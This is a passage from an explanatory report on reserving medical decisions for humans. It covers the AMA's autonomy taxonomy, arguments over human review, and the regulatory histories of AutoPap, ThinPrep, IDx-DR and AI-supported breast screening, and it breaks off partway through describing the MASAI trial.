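# Which decisions must stay with a human: precedents from medicine and university admissions

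## What it means to reserve a decision for a human

A reserved decision is one that a law, a professional rule or an institution's own policy requires a human to make, even where a machine could make it. Medicine has many such rules, and so do universities and examination bodies. Regulators and admissions offices were already setting them before the current generation of AI, when the machine was a scoring formula. Most of the disputes are about where the machine's part has to stop.

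Software can do more or less of the work of renewing a blood pressure prescription. A patient has taken the same tablet for two years and is about to run out. Someone has to look at recent readings, check for new medicines that might interact with the tablet, and then renew the prescription, change the dose or ask the patient to come in. Software that gathers the readings and the list of medicines, or also recommends a renewal, is an assistive system, because it gives information to a person who then makes the decision. If the software writes out the whole prescription for a doctor to approve or reject, there is a human in the loop, meaning that the software's output has no effect until a person has approved it. Software that sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy is an autonomous system, because its output takes effect without a person checking that case first.

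The timing of the doctor's check can also vary. Prior review comes before a decision takes effect, and retrospective review comes afterwards, for instance when a doctor reads a sample of last month's renewals. A clinic might add escalation, so that the software renews routine cases and passes a patient to a doctor when a set condition applies, such as a reading above a fixed limit. Without any of these, the software decides alone. These arrangements may all use the same technology and differ only in "how far the human sits from the decision", in the words of BOC's conference talk *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

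In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to full automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The framework separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A clinic could fully automate the first and last stages and leave the choice to a doctor, so a system often has no single level of automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also argues that a single scale wrongly assumes that more automation must mean less human control. A pharmacy system might process every renewal and still let a doctor set its limits and halt it at any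 time.

### A working classification from medical billing

The most widely used classification of medical AI comes from the code set that US doctors use for billing. The American Medical Association (AMA), the national doctors' organisation, maintains the code set, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides software into three categories by output.

Assistive software provides clinically relevant data but doesn't derive a score or draw a conclusion, so a doctor has to interpret the data. Augmentative software derives something new from the data, such as a risk score or an index, which the doctor uses in making a judgement. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion without a doctor involved at the time. The previous edition, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), gave one billing example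 for each, in that order: an electrocardiogram assessment of the risk of heart dysfunction, a non-invasive estimate of blood flow through the coronary arteries, and retinal imaging.

The AMA then splits the autonomous category into three levels. Applied to the blood pressure tablet, the whole scheme looks like this:

| What the software does | AMA category | What is left to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
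| Collects readings and the medicine list | Assistive | Interpret them and decide |
| Calculates a risk score | Augmentative | Use the score in deciding |
| Recommends renewal | Autonomous, Level I | Accept or reject before anything happens |
| Gives notice that it will renew unless stopped | Autonomous, Level II | Object in time |
| Renews and carries on renewing | Autonomous, Level III | Review results over many renewals and intervene if necessary |

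The AMA uses "autonomous" more broadly than most people would. At Level I, the software only assists, because nothing happens until a doctor agrees. The main change comes at Level II, where the software goes ahead unless a doctor objects. No category covers software that nobody oversees, since the AMA requires doctors to review performance even at Level III.

The scheme describes software and does not license it, but insurers can use it to match payment to the software's role, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, which also reports that the number of classified codes has grown from one in 2021 to 43. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA also adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. That policy is compatible with the AMA's billing codes for autonomous services only if "autonomous" is read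 in the billing sense, which covers software whose advice a doctor remains free to reject.

### Measuring a machine against a clinician

Arguments over reserved decisions in medicine rely on a few statistics, including sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 50 of them have the disease. If the software flags 45 of those 50 and clears 855 of the 950 healthy people, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. But it also flags the other 95 healthy people, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by about two to one. A developer can usually raise sensitivity or specificity at the expense of the other by changing the score at which the software raises a flag.

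Suppose doctors examine another 1,000 people, again with 50 cases, and find 46 of them, a sensitivity of 92%. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Say the margin is five percentage points. The software is only two points behind, but with so few cases chance could easily hide a larger gap. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 13 points worse to 9 points better, so the trial can't establish whether the software is within the margin. With 5,000 cases in each group and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between 0.9 and 3.1 points worse, and the software passes. But it still misses more disease than the doctors do, about 100 extra cases in every 5,000. A finding of non-inferiority means the loss is no bigger than the investigators had agreed to tolerate,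 and choosing the margin is a judgement about patients as much as about statistics.

### Why reserve a decision at all

The plainest reason to reserve a decision for a human is that a machine does the job worse. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), by ethicists at the University of Tübingen, defends medical discretion on this ground. A patient's freedom to choose deserves respect even when the choice is unwise, but the paper argues that medicine grants doctors freedom to decide only because it serves patients. If something else serves patients better, the paper argues, doctors' discretion may shrink. It holds that doctors still need that discretion, given the limits of the tools. Better machine performance can remove this reason more completely than any other.

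Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, consider the related argument that software trained on fallible human records can never be fully reliable. They call it inconclusive because some systems already appear more accurate than trained professionals. They also report the view that medicine will always have outliers and niche cases that call for human intuition. That is still a claim about performance, but it is harder to test because a trial with 5,000 patients provides almost no information about a complication that affects one person in 10,000.

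A decision may be reserved for a human because an error would be serious, even if errors are rare. The World Medical Association, an international body of doctors' organisations, holds that a system's explainability should be in proportion to the clinical risk and the system's autonomy. It asks for additional safeguards and oversight where life-and-death decisions cannot be fully explained (WMA, 2025). Better software makes errors rarer, but it does not make each one less serious. A doctor can usually correct a badly judged blood pressure prescription at the next reading, while a missed cancer may leave no second chance. Software errors can also affect more people, since a faulty update can reach every patient in the system at once, while a careless doctor harms only that doctor's own patients. Better performance can weaken this reason for reserving a decision by bringing the expected harm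 below the human level, but an institution might sensibly keep requiring a person to approve irreversible steps for some time after that.

Some errors also go unnoticed. Verdicchio and Perin point out that even the developers of deep learning systems struggle to interpret the criteria behind an output, and that an attacker can reverse a system's reading of an image by altering a few pixels, which no human would notice. They conclude that a doctor must not apply a diagnosis "blindly". Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues, however, that human minds are opaque too, and that software may explain other software better than a human reviewer could.

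Higher accuracy alone does not solve the problem of hidden errors, and may make it worse. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on device regulation, describes a partly self-driving car that might travel 100,000 kilometres before an accident, by which point the driver trusts it too much to take over in time. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Testing on cases with known answers, regular audits and software that reliably reports its own uncertainty would protect better against hidden errors than a few extra percentage points of accuracy.

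Other reasons concern what people deserve from those who decide about them, including a hearing, with reasons given for the decision. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Better records might have prevented the mistake, so on its own the case supports better machines as much as it supports human judges. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) makes an argument that does not depend on mistakes. It defines individual justice as assessing a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A statistical model only generalises from earlier cases, so no gain in accuracy will turn its output into individual justice.

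The need for a human hearing depends on the decision. Few patients want a hearing when they renew a prescription, but a student accused of cheating probably wants someone to hear their side. The hearing can also take place after a machine has decided. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

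Someone must also be answerable for the decision. Verdicchio and Perin argue that responsibility requires the capacity to deliberate under normal conditions and an awareness of one's decisions as one's own. AI systems lack that awareness, so blaming or punishing them would communicate nothing, and the duties have to fall on people. The WMA likewise places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment on the physician. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the US boards that license doctors, took a similar position in 2024. Law360 reported that under the FSMB's guidance, doctors remain responsible even when the hospital supplies the AI.

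This reason holds however well AI performs, but it is less clear that it requires a human to decide each case. Verdicchio and Perin themselves spread duties of care across designers, manufacturers, distributors and users, and a hospital could be accountable for its renewal software much as it is for its lifts. The WMA wants a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care, yet it accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently "under human accountability". Holding an individual doctor accountable is also awkward when no doctor could have checked the conclusion, because the doctor who signs for it takes the blame without having had control.

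Finally, the human relationship can be part of the service. The WMA lists human connection among its paramount considerations and would let patients request a human-only assessment where feasible. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue more broadly that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, called trust the foundation of medicine in an opinion article quoted by Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

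One argument for reserving a decision for a human is that people want to deal with another person. This argument is strong where patients come for human contact, as in psychotherapy, and weak where they never meet the pathologist who reads their slide. Making machines more accurate cannot remove it, but a change in people's preferences might. Huq suspects that the wish for a human interlocutor is "little more than an aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may not share it.

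### When the human requirement does harm

Requiring a human to decide has drawbacks, and they can fall on the people the rule is meant to protect. The most visible drawback is delay. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, law professor Cary Coglianese notes that some administrative systems leave people waiting years for a ruling, and suggests that many of them would prefer an automated one. Where specialists are scarce, patients whose scans aren't read by a machine may wait a very long time for a reading, or never get one.

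An institution can avoid the delay by having the human do less. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada under which AI would draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from the hearing transcripts and evidence, and a human referee would review and sign each one. The plan was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spends five minutes on a case can hardly have read the transcript, even though the decision would still formally be a human one.

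Huq's main objection is that human review may not make decisions more accurate overall. A person reviewing the decisions of a well-designed machine will correct some errors and add new ones. If people can request review only of refusals, or only of approvals, the resulting errors will also fall unevenly across the population. Huq borrows the phrase "undue process" for a safeguard that leaves the people subject to it worse off overall.

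The examples offered for this vary in strength. After the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. That shows inconsistency, but error can't be measured without an agreed correct sentence. Studies of probation officers provide stronger evidence because reoffending can be observed. When officers overrode a risk assessment tool, predictions became less accurate. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, dropped an effective model for locating defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer of them.

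A person is sometimes too slow to control a device safely in real time. The RAPS textbook describes an eye surgery robot for which real-time human control may be less safe than none, because the surgeon has limited awareness of what the device is sensing. The textbook recommends continuous oversight and periodic retrospective review.

None of this shows that machines should decide everything. Huq's argument covers high-volume decisions with good historical data, and leaves out most of what happens in a trial. Huq also accepts that machine learning is poorly suited to questions of cause or value. For the decisions the argument does cover, Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Solove and Matsumi reply that such comparisons start from the flaws of human judgement and fail to account for the full complexity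 of deciding about people, an objection that applies more strongly to parole decisions than to decisions about pipes.

Others doubt that putting a human in the loop works, but still want people involved. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a paper by bioethicists, criticizes regulators for often adding a human without specifying what the person should do, and assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both human and machine. It proposes that patients help interpret the machine's output. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the right has neither secured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and proposes human involvement "before, after, and above the loop" instead. For the prescription renewals, that could mean that doctors set the criteria, hear complaints and can withdraw the software, but nobody signs individual renewals.

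### Who can draw the line

Several kinds of body can reserve a decision for a human, and a legislature has the widest powers. It can require a licensed human for a task, or change what counts as a licence. A 2026 bill in the Iowa Legislature would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" for AI service providers, with a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse among its members.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device and for what stated use, so it can clear software as an aid to a clinician or allow it to report a result by itself. State licensing boards, not the FDA, supervise doctors. They can discipline a doctor who relies on software carelessly, but they have no comparable power over the company that made it. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Recommendations on the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of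 AI into Clinical Practice* (2024) gave these boards a common starting point, though each can still set its own policy.

Courts act case by case, usually after someone has objected. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Huq recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a risk score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but the score may not be the determinative factor. Data protection authorities regulate the use of personal information, and in the European Union they enforce a rule against solely automated decisions, the legal term for decisions about a person in which no human took a meaningful part.

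A hospital, insurer or university can reserve more decisions for a human than the law requires, but not fewer. It also sets the details that determine whether reserving a decision has any effect, such as who reviews a case, with what information and for how long. Professional associations like the AMA and the WMA cannot compel any of this. They try to persuade institutions, and the AMA also has influence through its billing codes.

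These bodies do not always agree. Some US states now run regulatory sandboxes, in which a government waives certain rules for a company for a limited time and under set conditions. Utah's AI office went ahead with a pilot of AI prescription renewals although the state's medical licensing board had called for its suspension. Eleven organisations protested in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026). Two months earlier, the federation's *New Workgroup on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Practice* (2026) had announced a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards facing AI tools and sandboxes.

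## Cervical smears and diabetic eye screening: tests the US regulator let machines read alone

In May 1998 the FDA allowed a machine called AutoPap to report some cervical smears as normal without anyone looking at them. Twenty years later the agency authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It introduced IDx-DR as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, although AutoPap had already been doing this for the smears least likely to be abnormal.

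### AutoPap: from second check to first reader

For a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician scrapes cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for cancerous or precancerous cells and passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. Each slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and takes five to ten minutes to read, according to TriPath Imaging's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report of the company that had absorbed AutoPap's maker. About 92% of American smears were negative. Because fatigue makes misses more likely, federal rules limited each cytotechnologist to 100 slides a day. The rules also required laboratories to re-read 10% of the slides first called negative.

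Laboratories first used AutoPap to meet the re-reading rule. In September 1995 the FDA approved it for quality control only. The agency's notice, *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996), restricted the machine to slides that a cytologist had already classified as normal. If AutoPap missed an abnormal slide at this stage, it only failed to correct a mistake that a person had already made.

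In June 1996 the maker, NeoPath, applied to let AutoPap read slides first. The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*, a trade newsletter item, reported that the FDA's advisory panel on pathology devices recommended against it that September and asked for prospective studies comparing AutoPap with conventional review. The request made sense because a machine that rechecks slides receives only those a person has passed, so its record in that job is weak evidence of how it would handle the full mix of slides. As late as December 1997, CDC's *Appendix B. Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides* listed two approved automated systems, AutoPap and its rival PAPNET, and neither could make the initial reading.

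NeoPath returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, according to Medtech Insight's *In Brief*. Its chief executive, Alan Nelson, told The Dark Report, a newsletter for laboratory managers, that the company had deliberately not asked for the largest share of slides it thought the machine could handle (*Special Update! Automated Cytology Technology*, 1998). At 25% of slides, he said, the data showed superiority over existing practice. FDA's *Hematology and Pathology Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* (1998) limited the agenda to whether the machine could select a group of smears for no further review. On 28 January 1998 the panel voted 8 to 0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NEOPATH AUTOPAP AUTOMATED PAP SMEAR ANALYZER RECOMMENDED FOR PRIMARY SCREENING*. The FDA approved the new use on 5 May.

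Not everyone in the industry wanted machines to read smears alone. Neuromedical Systems, which made PAPNET, told The Dark Report that a human should make the final diagnosis. That principle suited its product, which picked out suspicious cells for a person to look at. The company was also seeking approval for first reading.

### How AutoPap sorted slides

AutoPap scanned each slide through a microscope and scored many small areas for the features of single cells and groups of cells. It then combined these scores into one for the whole slide, between 0 and 1 (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2009, *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*). A higher score meant a greater chance of a significant abnormality. Slides below a set threshold, up to 25% of those successfully processed, went straight to the archive as normal. Cytotechnologists read all the others, with a report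 showing how each ranked.

The FDA's approval record, *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, also required the machine, AutoPap, to select at least 15% of processed slides for a second manual review. TriPath Imaging explained that AutoPap chose the highest-ranking slides among those the first human reader had called normal, so people rechecked the slides where a miss was most likely. The old rule had allowed a random sample, most of which was bound to be healthy.

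The approval excluded slides that a laboratory had designated as high risk. Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* gives examples, including slides from women with a previous abnormal result, an HIV infection or bleeding after menopause. AutoPap could clear a slide or leave it for a person, but it could not diagnose disease.

At about the average American rate, a laboratory that receives 10,000 ordinary slides would have 800 abnormal ones. Without a machine, people would read all 10,000 and re-read a random tenth of the negatives, or roughly 920 slides. If the first readers missed a quarter of the abnormal slides, which is close to the rate for manual reading in a later trial of a different device, they would miss 200, and the re-read slides would include only about 20 of those.

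At its limit, AutoPap sends 2,500 of 10,000 slides to the archive unseen, people read the other 7,500, and 1,500 get a second look. If ten abnormal slides are archived by mistake, the laboratory still finds more disease overall as long as the targeted second look catches more than ten additional misses compared with a random one. But the women who benefit are different from the ten whose slides nobody saw, and those ten may have to wait for their next routine smear. Precancerous changes usually take years to become invasive, so regular screening often gives a second chance to find them. This makes it safer to try an autonomous system on smears than on a test done only once.

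### What the trial compared

Wilbur, Prey, Miller and colleagues (1998), in *The AutoPap system for primary screening in cervical cytology*, compared screening with and without AutoPap on the same slides. Laboratories first processed the slides as usual, with a cytotechnologist's reading and a random 10% recheck. AutoPap then set aside about a quarter of the slides, and people read the rest and rechecked those it had ranked highest. When the two methods disagreed about a slide, a separate review determined the correct answer.

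The AutoPap arm found significantly more abnormal slides, both when borderline results were counted and when only definite precancerous changes or worse were, and specificity also improved. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* gave the study's size as more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, somewhat fewer than NeoPath was reported to have submitted. The magazine's later article on malpractice said the system had helped catch 33% more abnormalities, including two possible cancers that technicians had missed.

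These results support the arrangement as a whole, but it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the machine's own reading of the quarter of slides it cleared. Better rechecking could have produced most of it. Only disagreements between the two arms triggered the extra review, so an abnormal slide that both called normal would have gone undetected. The trial was therefore better at ranking the two methods than at measuring how much disease either one missed.

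Later studies give more direct reassurance about the archive. Pantanowitz and colleagues list a 1999 study in which slides with high-grade precancerous changes ranked in the top three fifths, and a 2002 study in which all slides with such changes, or anything worse, ranked in the top two fifths. The most dangerous slides therefore ranked far from the threshold for clearance. Mild abnormalities are harder to distinguish from normal slides, but missing one matters less.

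### Eight years of use

By 2006 AutoPap was called FocalPoint, and some large laboratories relied on it. *How Pap test automation is playing out* (Titus, 2006) reported that at the Kaiser health system's laboratories in northern California, the machine classified around 20% of cases as negative with no cytotechnologist review. Gene Pawlick, the medical director there, called this a godsend during a staff shortage. In its original study of the machine, the laboratory had found 53 additional cases of high-grade precancer or very early cancer in one year.

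At Massachusetts General Hospital, about a fifth of the slides that went through the system got no human review. David Wilbur, who ran the hospital's cytology service, pointed out that a slide nobody reads can't produce a human false alarm, and that false alarms are the main error that reading adds in very low-risk women. Wilbur had also led the 1998 trial, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but his reasoning is right. When almost nobody in a group has the disease, human reviewers find few cases and still send some healthy women for further tests.

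The exclusion of high-risk slides caused more trouble than the 25% limit. Users complained to Titus, mostly anonymously, that it was odd to deny the more sensitive method to the women who most needed it. The FDA was reportedly concerned that many abnormal slides in a batch would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. Users replied that the clearance threshold was fixed, so a slide that scored above it could never be archived, whatever else was in the batch. Some laboratories ran high-risk slides anyway and then read them by hand. Another laboratory often learned a patient's risk status only after loading the slides and had to remove them, which cut its share of unseen slides from 23 or 24% to about 18%.

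The FDA's limit was partly a regulatory choice. Titus found that many European laboratories let the machine clear up to 50% of slides. A former employee questioned whether the machine suited slides made by a newer liquid-based method, and the FDA announced an inspection. TriPath Imaging judged the allegations to be without merit. In 2001 the FDA extended the approval to slides made by this method.

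Good evidence from routine practice stayed scarce, partly because of liability. Wilbur doubted that any big commercial laboratory would publish its results on a million smears, because announcing that it had got 98% right would invite lawyers to ask about the other 2%. Pathologists told Titus they relied heavily on the original trials and on salespeople. Even an autonomous system that works well is hard to supervise if its users are afraid to publish their errors.

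### The ThinPrep imager keeps a person at the microscope

The main competing system, the ThinPrep imager, now made by Hologic, scans a slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for a cytotechnologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative. If any looks abnormal, the cytotechnologist reviews the whole slide. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* requires a person to look at the selected fields on every slide the machine screens.

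In Hologic's trial, whose main analysis included 9,550 patients, readers using the imager found 82.0% of the slides that were borderline or worse, compared with 75.6% for manual reading. For high-grade precancer and cancer the figures were 79.9% and 74.1%, but that difference could have been due to chance. Specificity was nearly the same for both methods.

The FDA later gave laboratories a way to count the work. Under the weights that Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, presented for the agency, looking at the fields alone counts as half a slide, and looking at the fields and then the whole slide counts as one and a half. In Hologic's trial, 22% of slides needed the full review. For the laboratory with 10,000 slides, this gives:

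| | Manual reading | AutoPap at its 25% limit | ThinPrep imager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides no person sees | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Slides a person first reads in full | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,200 |
| Slides where a person sees only 22 fields | 0 | 0 | 7,800 |
| Second readings | 920 | 1,500 | 920 |
| Total work, in full slides | 10,920 | 9,000 | 8,120 |

The arrangement that keeps a person on every slide takes less human work than the autonomous one, because it gives the person much less to look at. On 7,800 slides, the cytotechnologist sees only the 22 fields the machine selects and can't notice an abnormal cell outside them. In the trials described by Faison, readers were not allowed to look beyond those fields, because doing so would have made the machine seem more accurate than it was. The imager therefore satisfies a rule that a human must review every slide, even though most of a slide may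 go unseen.

AutoPap's own makers moved in this direction with a guided version of FocalPoint, which shows a cytotechnologist ten fields. Hologic's newer system, Genius, uses AI to select images from a digital scan, and the FDA describes its algorithm as assisting in the review. According to Innolitics' *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*, the reviewer decides the diagnostic category and goes back to the glass slide if uncertain. In a study of 1,994 slides, reviewers using Genius detected 89.1% of definite precancers and worse, compared with 84.7% for the comparison method. Software in this field has become more accurate without becoming more autonomous. Researchers working on mammograms have since tried AutoPap's idea of clearing the least suspicious cases.

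### IDx-DR: two answers from a photograph

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can threaten a person's sight before they notice anything wrong. People with diabetes are supposed to have their eyes checked regularly, but many don't. IDx-DR, now sold by Digital Diagnostics as LumineticsCore, lets them have the check at the doctor's office they already visit.

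A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera, and nobody in the office has to know how to interpret them. If the photographs are good enough, the software either reports more than mild diabetic retinopathy and advises a visit to an eye specialist, or reports a negative result and advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result, and the staff can retake them or refer the patient.

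The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It told doctors not to use the software for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, for those who had already had laser treatment or injections in the eye, or during pregnancy. These patients go to a specialist anyway. Like the exclusion for high-risk smears, this one covered the people for whom a wrong "normal" would do the most harm. IDx-DR also does not check for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a negative result does not mean the eye is healthy.

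Both devices decide only whether a result is normal, and they pass every other case to a human. AutoPap leaves the slide for a cytotechnologist, and IDx-DR sends the patient to an eye specialist. A person can then correct a false alarm, but this does not help a patient whom the machine wrongly clears. Protection for those patients has to come from the machine's sensitivity, the exclusions and repeat testing, which is why the trial mattered so much.

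### The 900-patient trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin, Birch and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites in the United States. The developer locked the software before the trial began. Existing clinic staff with no experience of imaging eyes took the photographs after four hours of training. The trial therefore tested the camera, the staff and the software together, in the setting where a clinic would use them.

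The investigators and the FDA had agreed in advance on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of the 198 and cleared 556 of the other 621. Adjusted for the deliberate recruitment of some higher-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, both above target. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little under 85%.

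Of the 581 people who received a negative result, 25 (about 4%) had the disease. Of the 238 who received a referral, 65 (about 27%) did not need it. In a clinic whose patients have less eye disease, a smaller share of negative results would be wrong and a larger share of referrals would be unnecessary.

The software was scored against grades from the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, an independent group that grades retinal images for clinical trials. Its graders did not see the software's results, and they worked from better material than the software had: wider photographs taken by professional photographers, and scans that show swelling in the centre of the retina. If the software had been compared with an ordinary eye doctor instead, it could have copied the doctor's misses and still scored 100%. Abràmoff and colleagues cited earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining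 patients directly found between about a third and three quarters of the disease that this kind of grading detects. The centre's grading scale was also based on long studies of which patients went on to lose their sight, so its grades were tied to outcomes in a way that one doctor's opinion is not.

Independence mattered for a plainer reason as well. IDx paid for the trial, and Michael Abràmoff, its lead author, had founded the company.

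The choice of standard can change the result a great deal. *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System* (van der Heijden, Abràmoff, Verbraak and colleagues, 2018) compared the software with experts who applied two grading schemes to the same patients, about 900 people in routine diabetes care in the Netherlands. The software's sensitivity was 91% under one scheme and 68% under the other, which counted milder damage as worth a referral. Whether such damage is worth a referral is a medical decision that somebody has to make before any trial can start.

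### Better attendance, limited use

The best later evidence is about whether patients get examined at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI eye examination during a diabetes appointment or a referral for an ordinary one. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the other group within six months. Comparing the software's diagnoses with a specialist's leaves out this difference, because a specialist can't diagnose patients who don't attend.

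The same trial showed a weakness in the default of referral to a human, which protects patients only if they can get to one. Of the young people whom the software flagged, 64% went on to see a specialist, which was still much better than the 22% in the comparison group.

Adoption has been slow. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu, Theodorou and colleagues, 2023) found more than 10,000 claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy between 2018 and mid-2023, although over 38 million people in the US have diabetes. Use of medical AI was concentrated in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals, where specialists are easiest to find, so the software had mostly not reached the patients for whom the case for using it is strongest.

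The practical obstacles have shrunk since then. The FDA has cleared competing systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The American Diabetes Association's 2025 standards of care accept FDA-authorised AI for retinopathy screening. Since 2021, doctors have also been able to bill for autonomous retinal imaging under its own code. A clinic still has to buy the camera, find time for the photographs and have somewhere to send the patients who test positive.

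### Should the maker carry the liability?

With AutoPap, responsibility stayed with the laboratory. The machine's users had to work under a qualified supervisor, and TriPath Imaging advertised it to laboratories as a way to reduce their exposure to claims over missed disease. The maker of IDx-DR argued that it should take on the liability itself.

Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) argue in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* that the maker of an autonomous system should answer for its results and carry malpractice insurance. When software assists a doctor, the doctor can weigh its advice and remains liable for the decision. But a family practice buys an autonomous system because nobody there can read a retinal photograph, so the doctor cannot weigh the result. The maker chose the training data, set the threshold and claimed that the system works without supervision. IDx undertook to accept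 this liability and carry the insurance. AMA policy had already called on developers of autonomous systems in 2019 to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

The argument is a good one for the reading itself. It also gives the company a financial reason to keep the approved use narrow and to withhold a result when a photograph is poor. But the reading is only one part of the service. A clinic makes its own mistake if it tests a patient with symptoms, against the instructions, or never passes on a positive result. If the patient then loses sight, the company and the clinic may well disagree about whose mistake caused it.

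A company's promise to cover liability may pay a clinic's costs without making it easier for the patient to prove a claim, and it is worth only as much as the insurance behind it. A contract also cannot bind a licensing board, so a doctor whom the maker fully insures against a lawsuit could still have to defend the same decision before a board. Liability came up again in the terms of Utah's pilot, where the machine issues prescriptions rather than referrals.

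## Breast screening: replacing one reader, then both

Screening programmes across Europe have two people, usually radiologists, read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). About 97% of the images are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes software for reading them. Radiologists are in short supply, so researchers have tested using AI to reduce this work. In some trials, a single radiologist read most images. In another, software cleared the least suspicious images without anyone looking at them, as AutoPap did with smears. In September 2026 Vara announced that it had European permission to sell software that does this.

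### Why two people read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading because one reader misses cancers that another would catch. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. A programme that screens 100,000 women would therefore find 44 more cancers but need 100,000 more readings. When the two readers disagree, other radiologists usually help decide.

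Screening can lead to an unnecessary recall or a missed cancer. A recall is an invitation to come back for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, and most women who receive one do not have cancer. A missed cancer may later appear as an interval cancer, meaning one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Some interval cancers are new and grow quickly, but Lång and colleagues report that 20 to 30% show highly suspicious signs when someone re-examines the earlier mammogram.

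Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. They are also the most direct measure of the harm to women if a programme removes a reader and misses more cancers as a result. Counting them takes two years or more, so most studies of AI report only the cancers found at screening.

### One radiologist for most women

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, was run at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by the program Transpara. The program scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists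 read the images without these marks, then turned the marks on.

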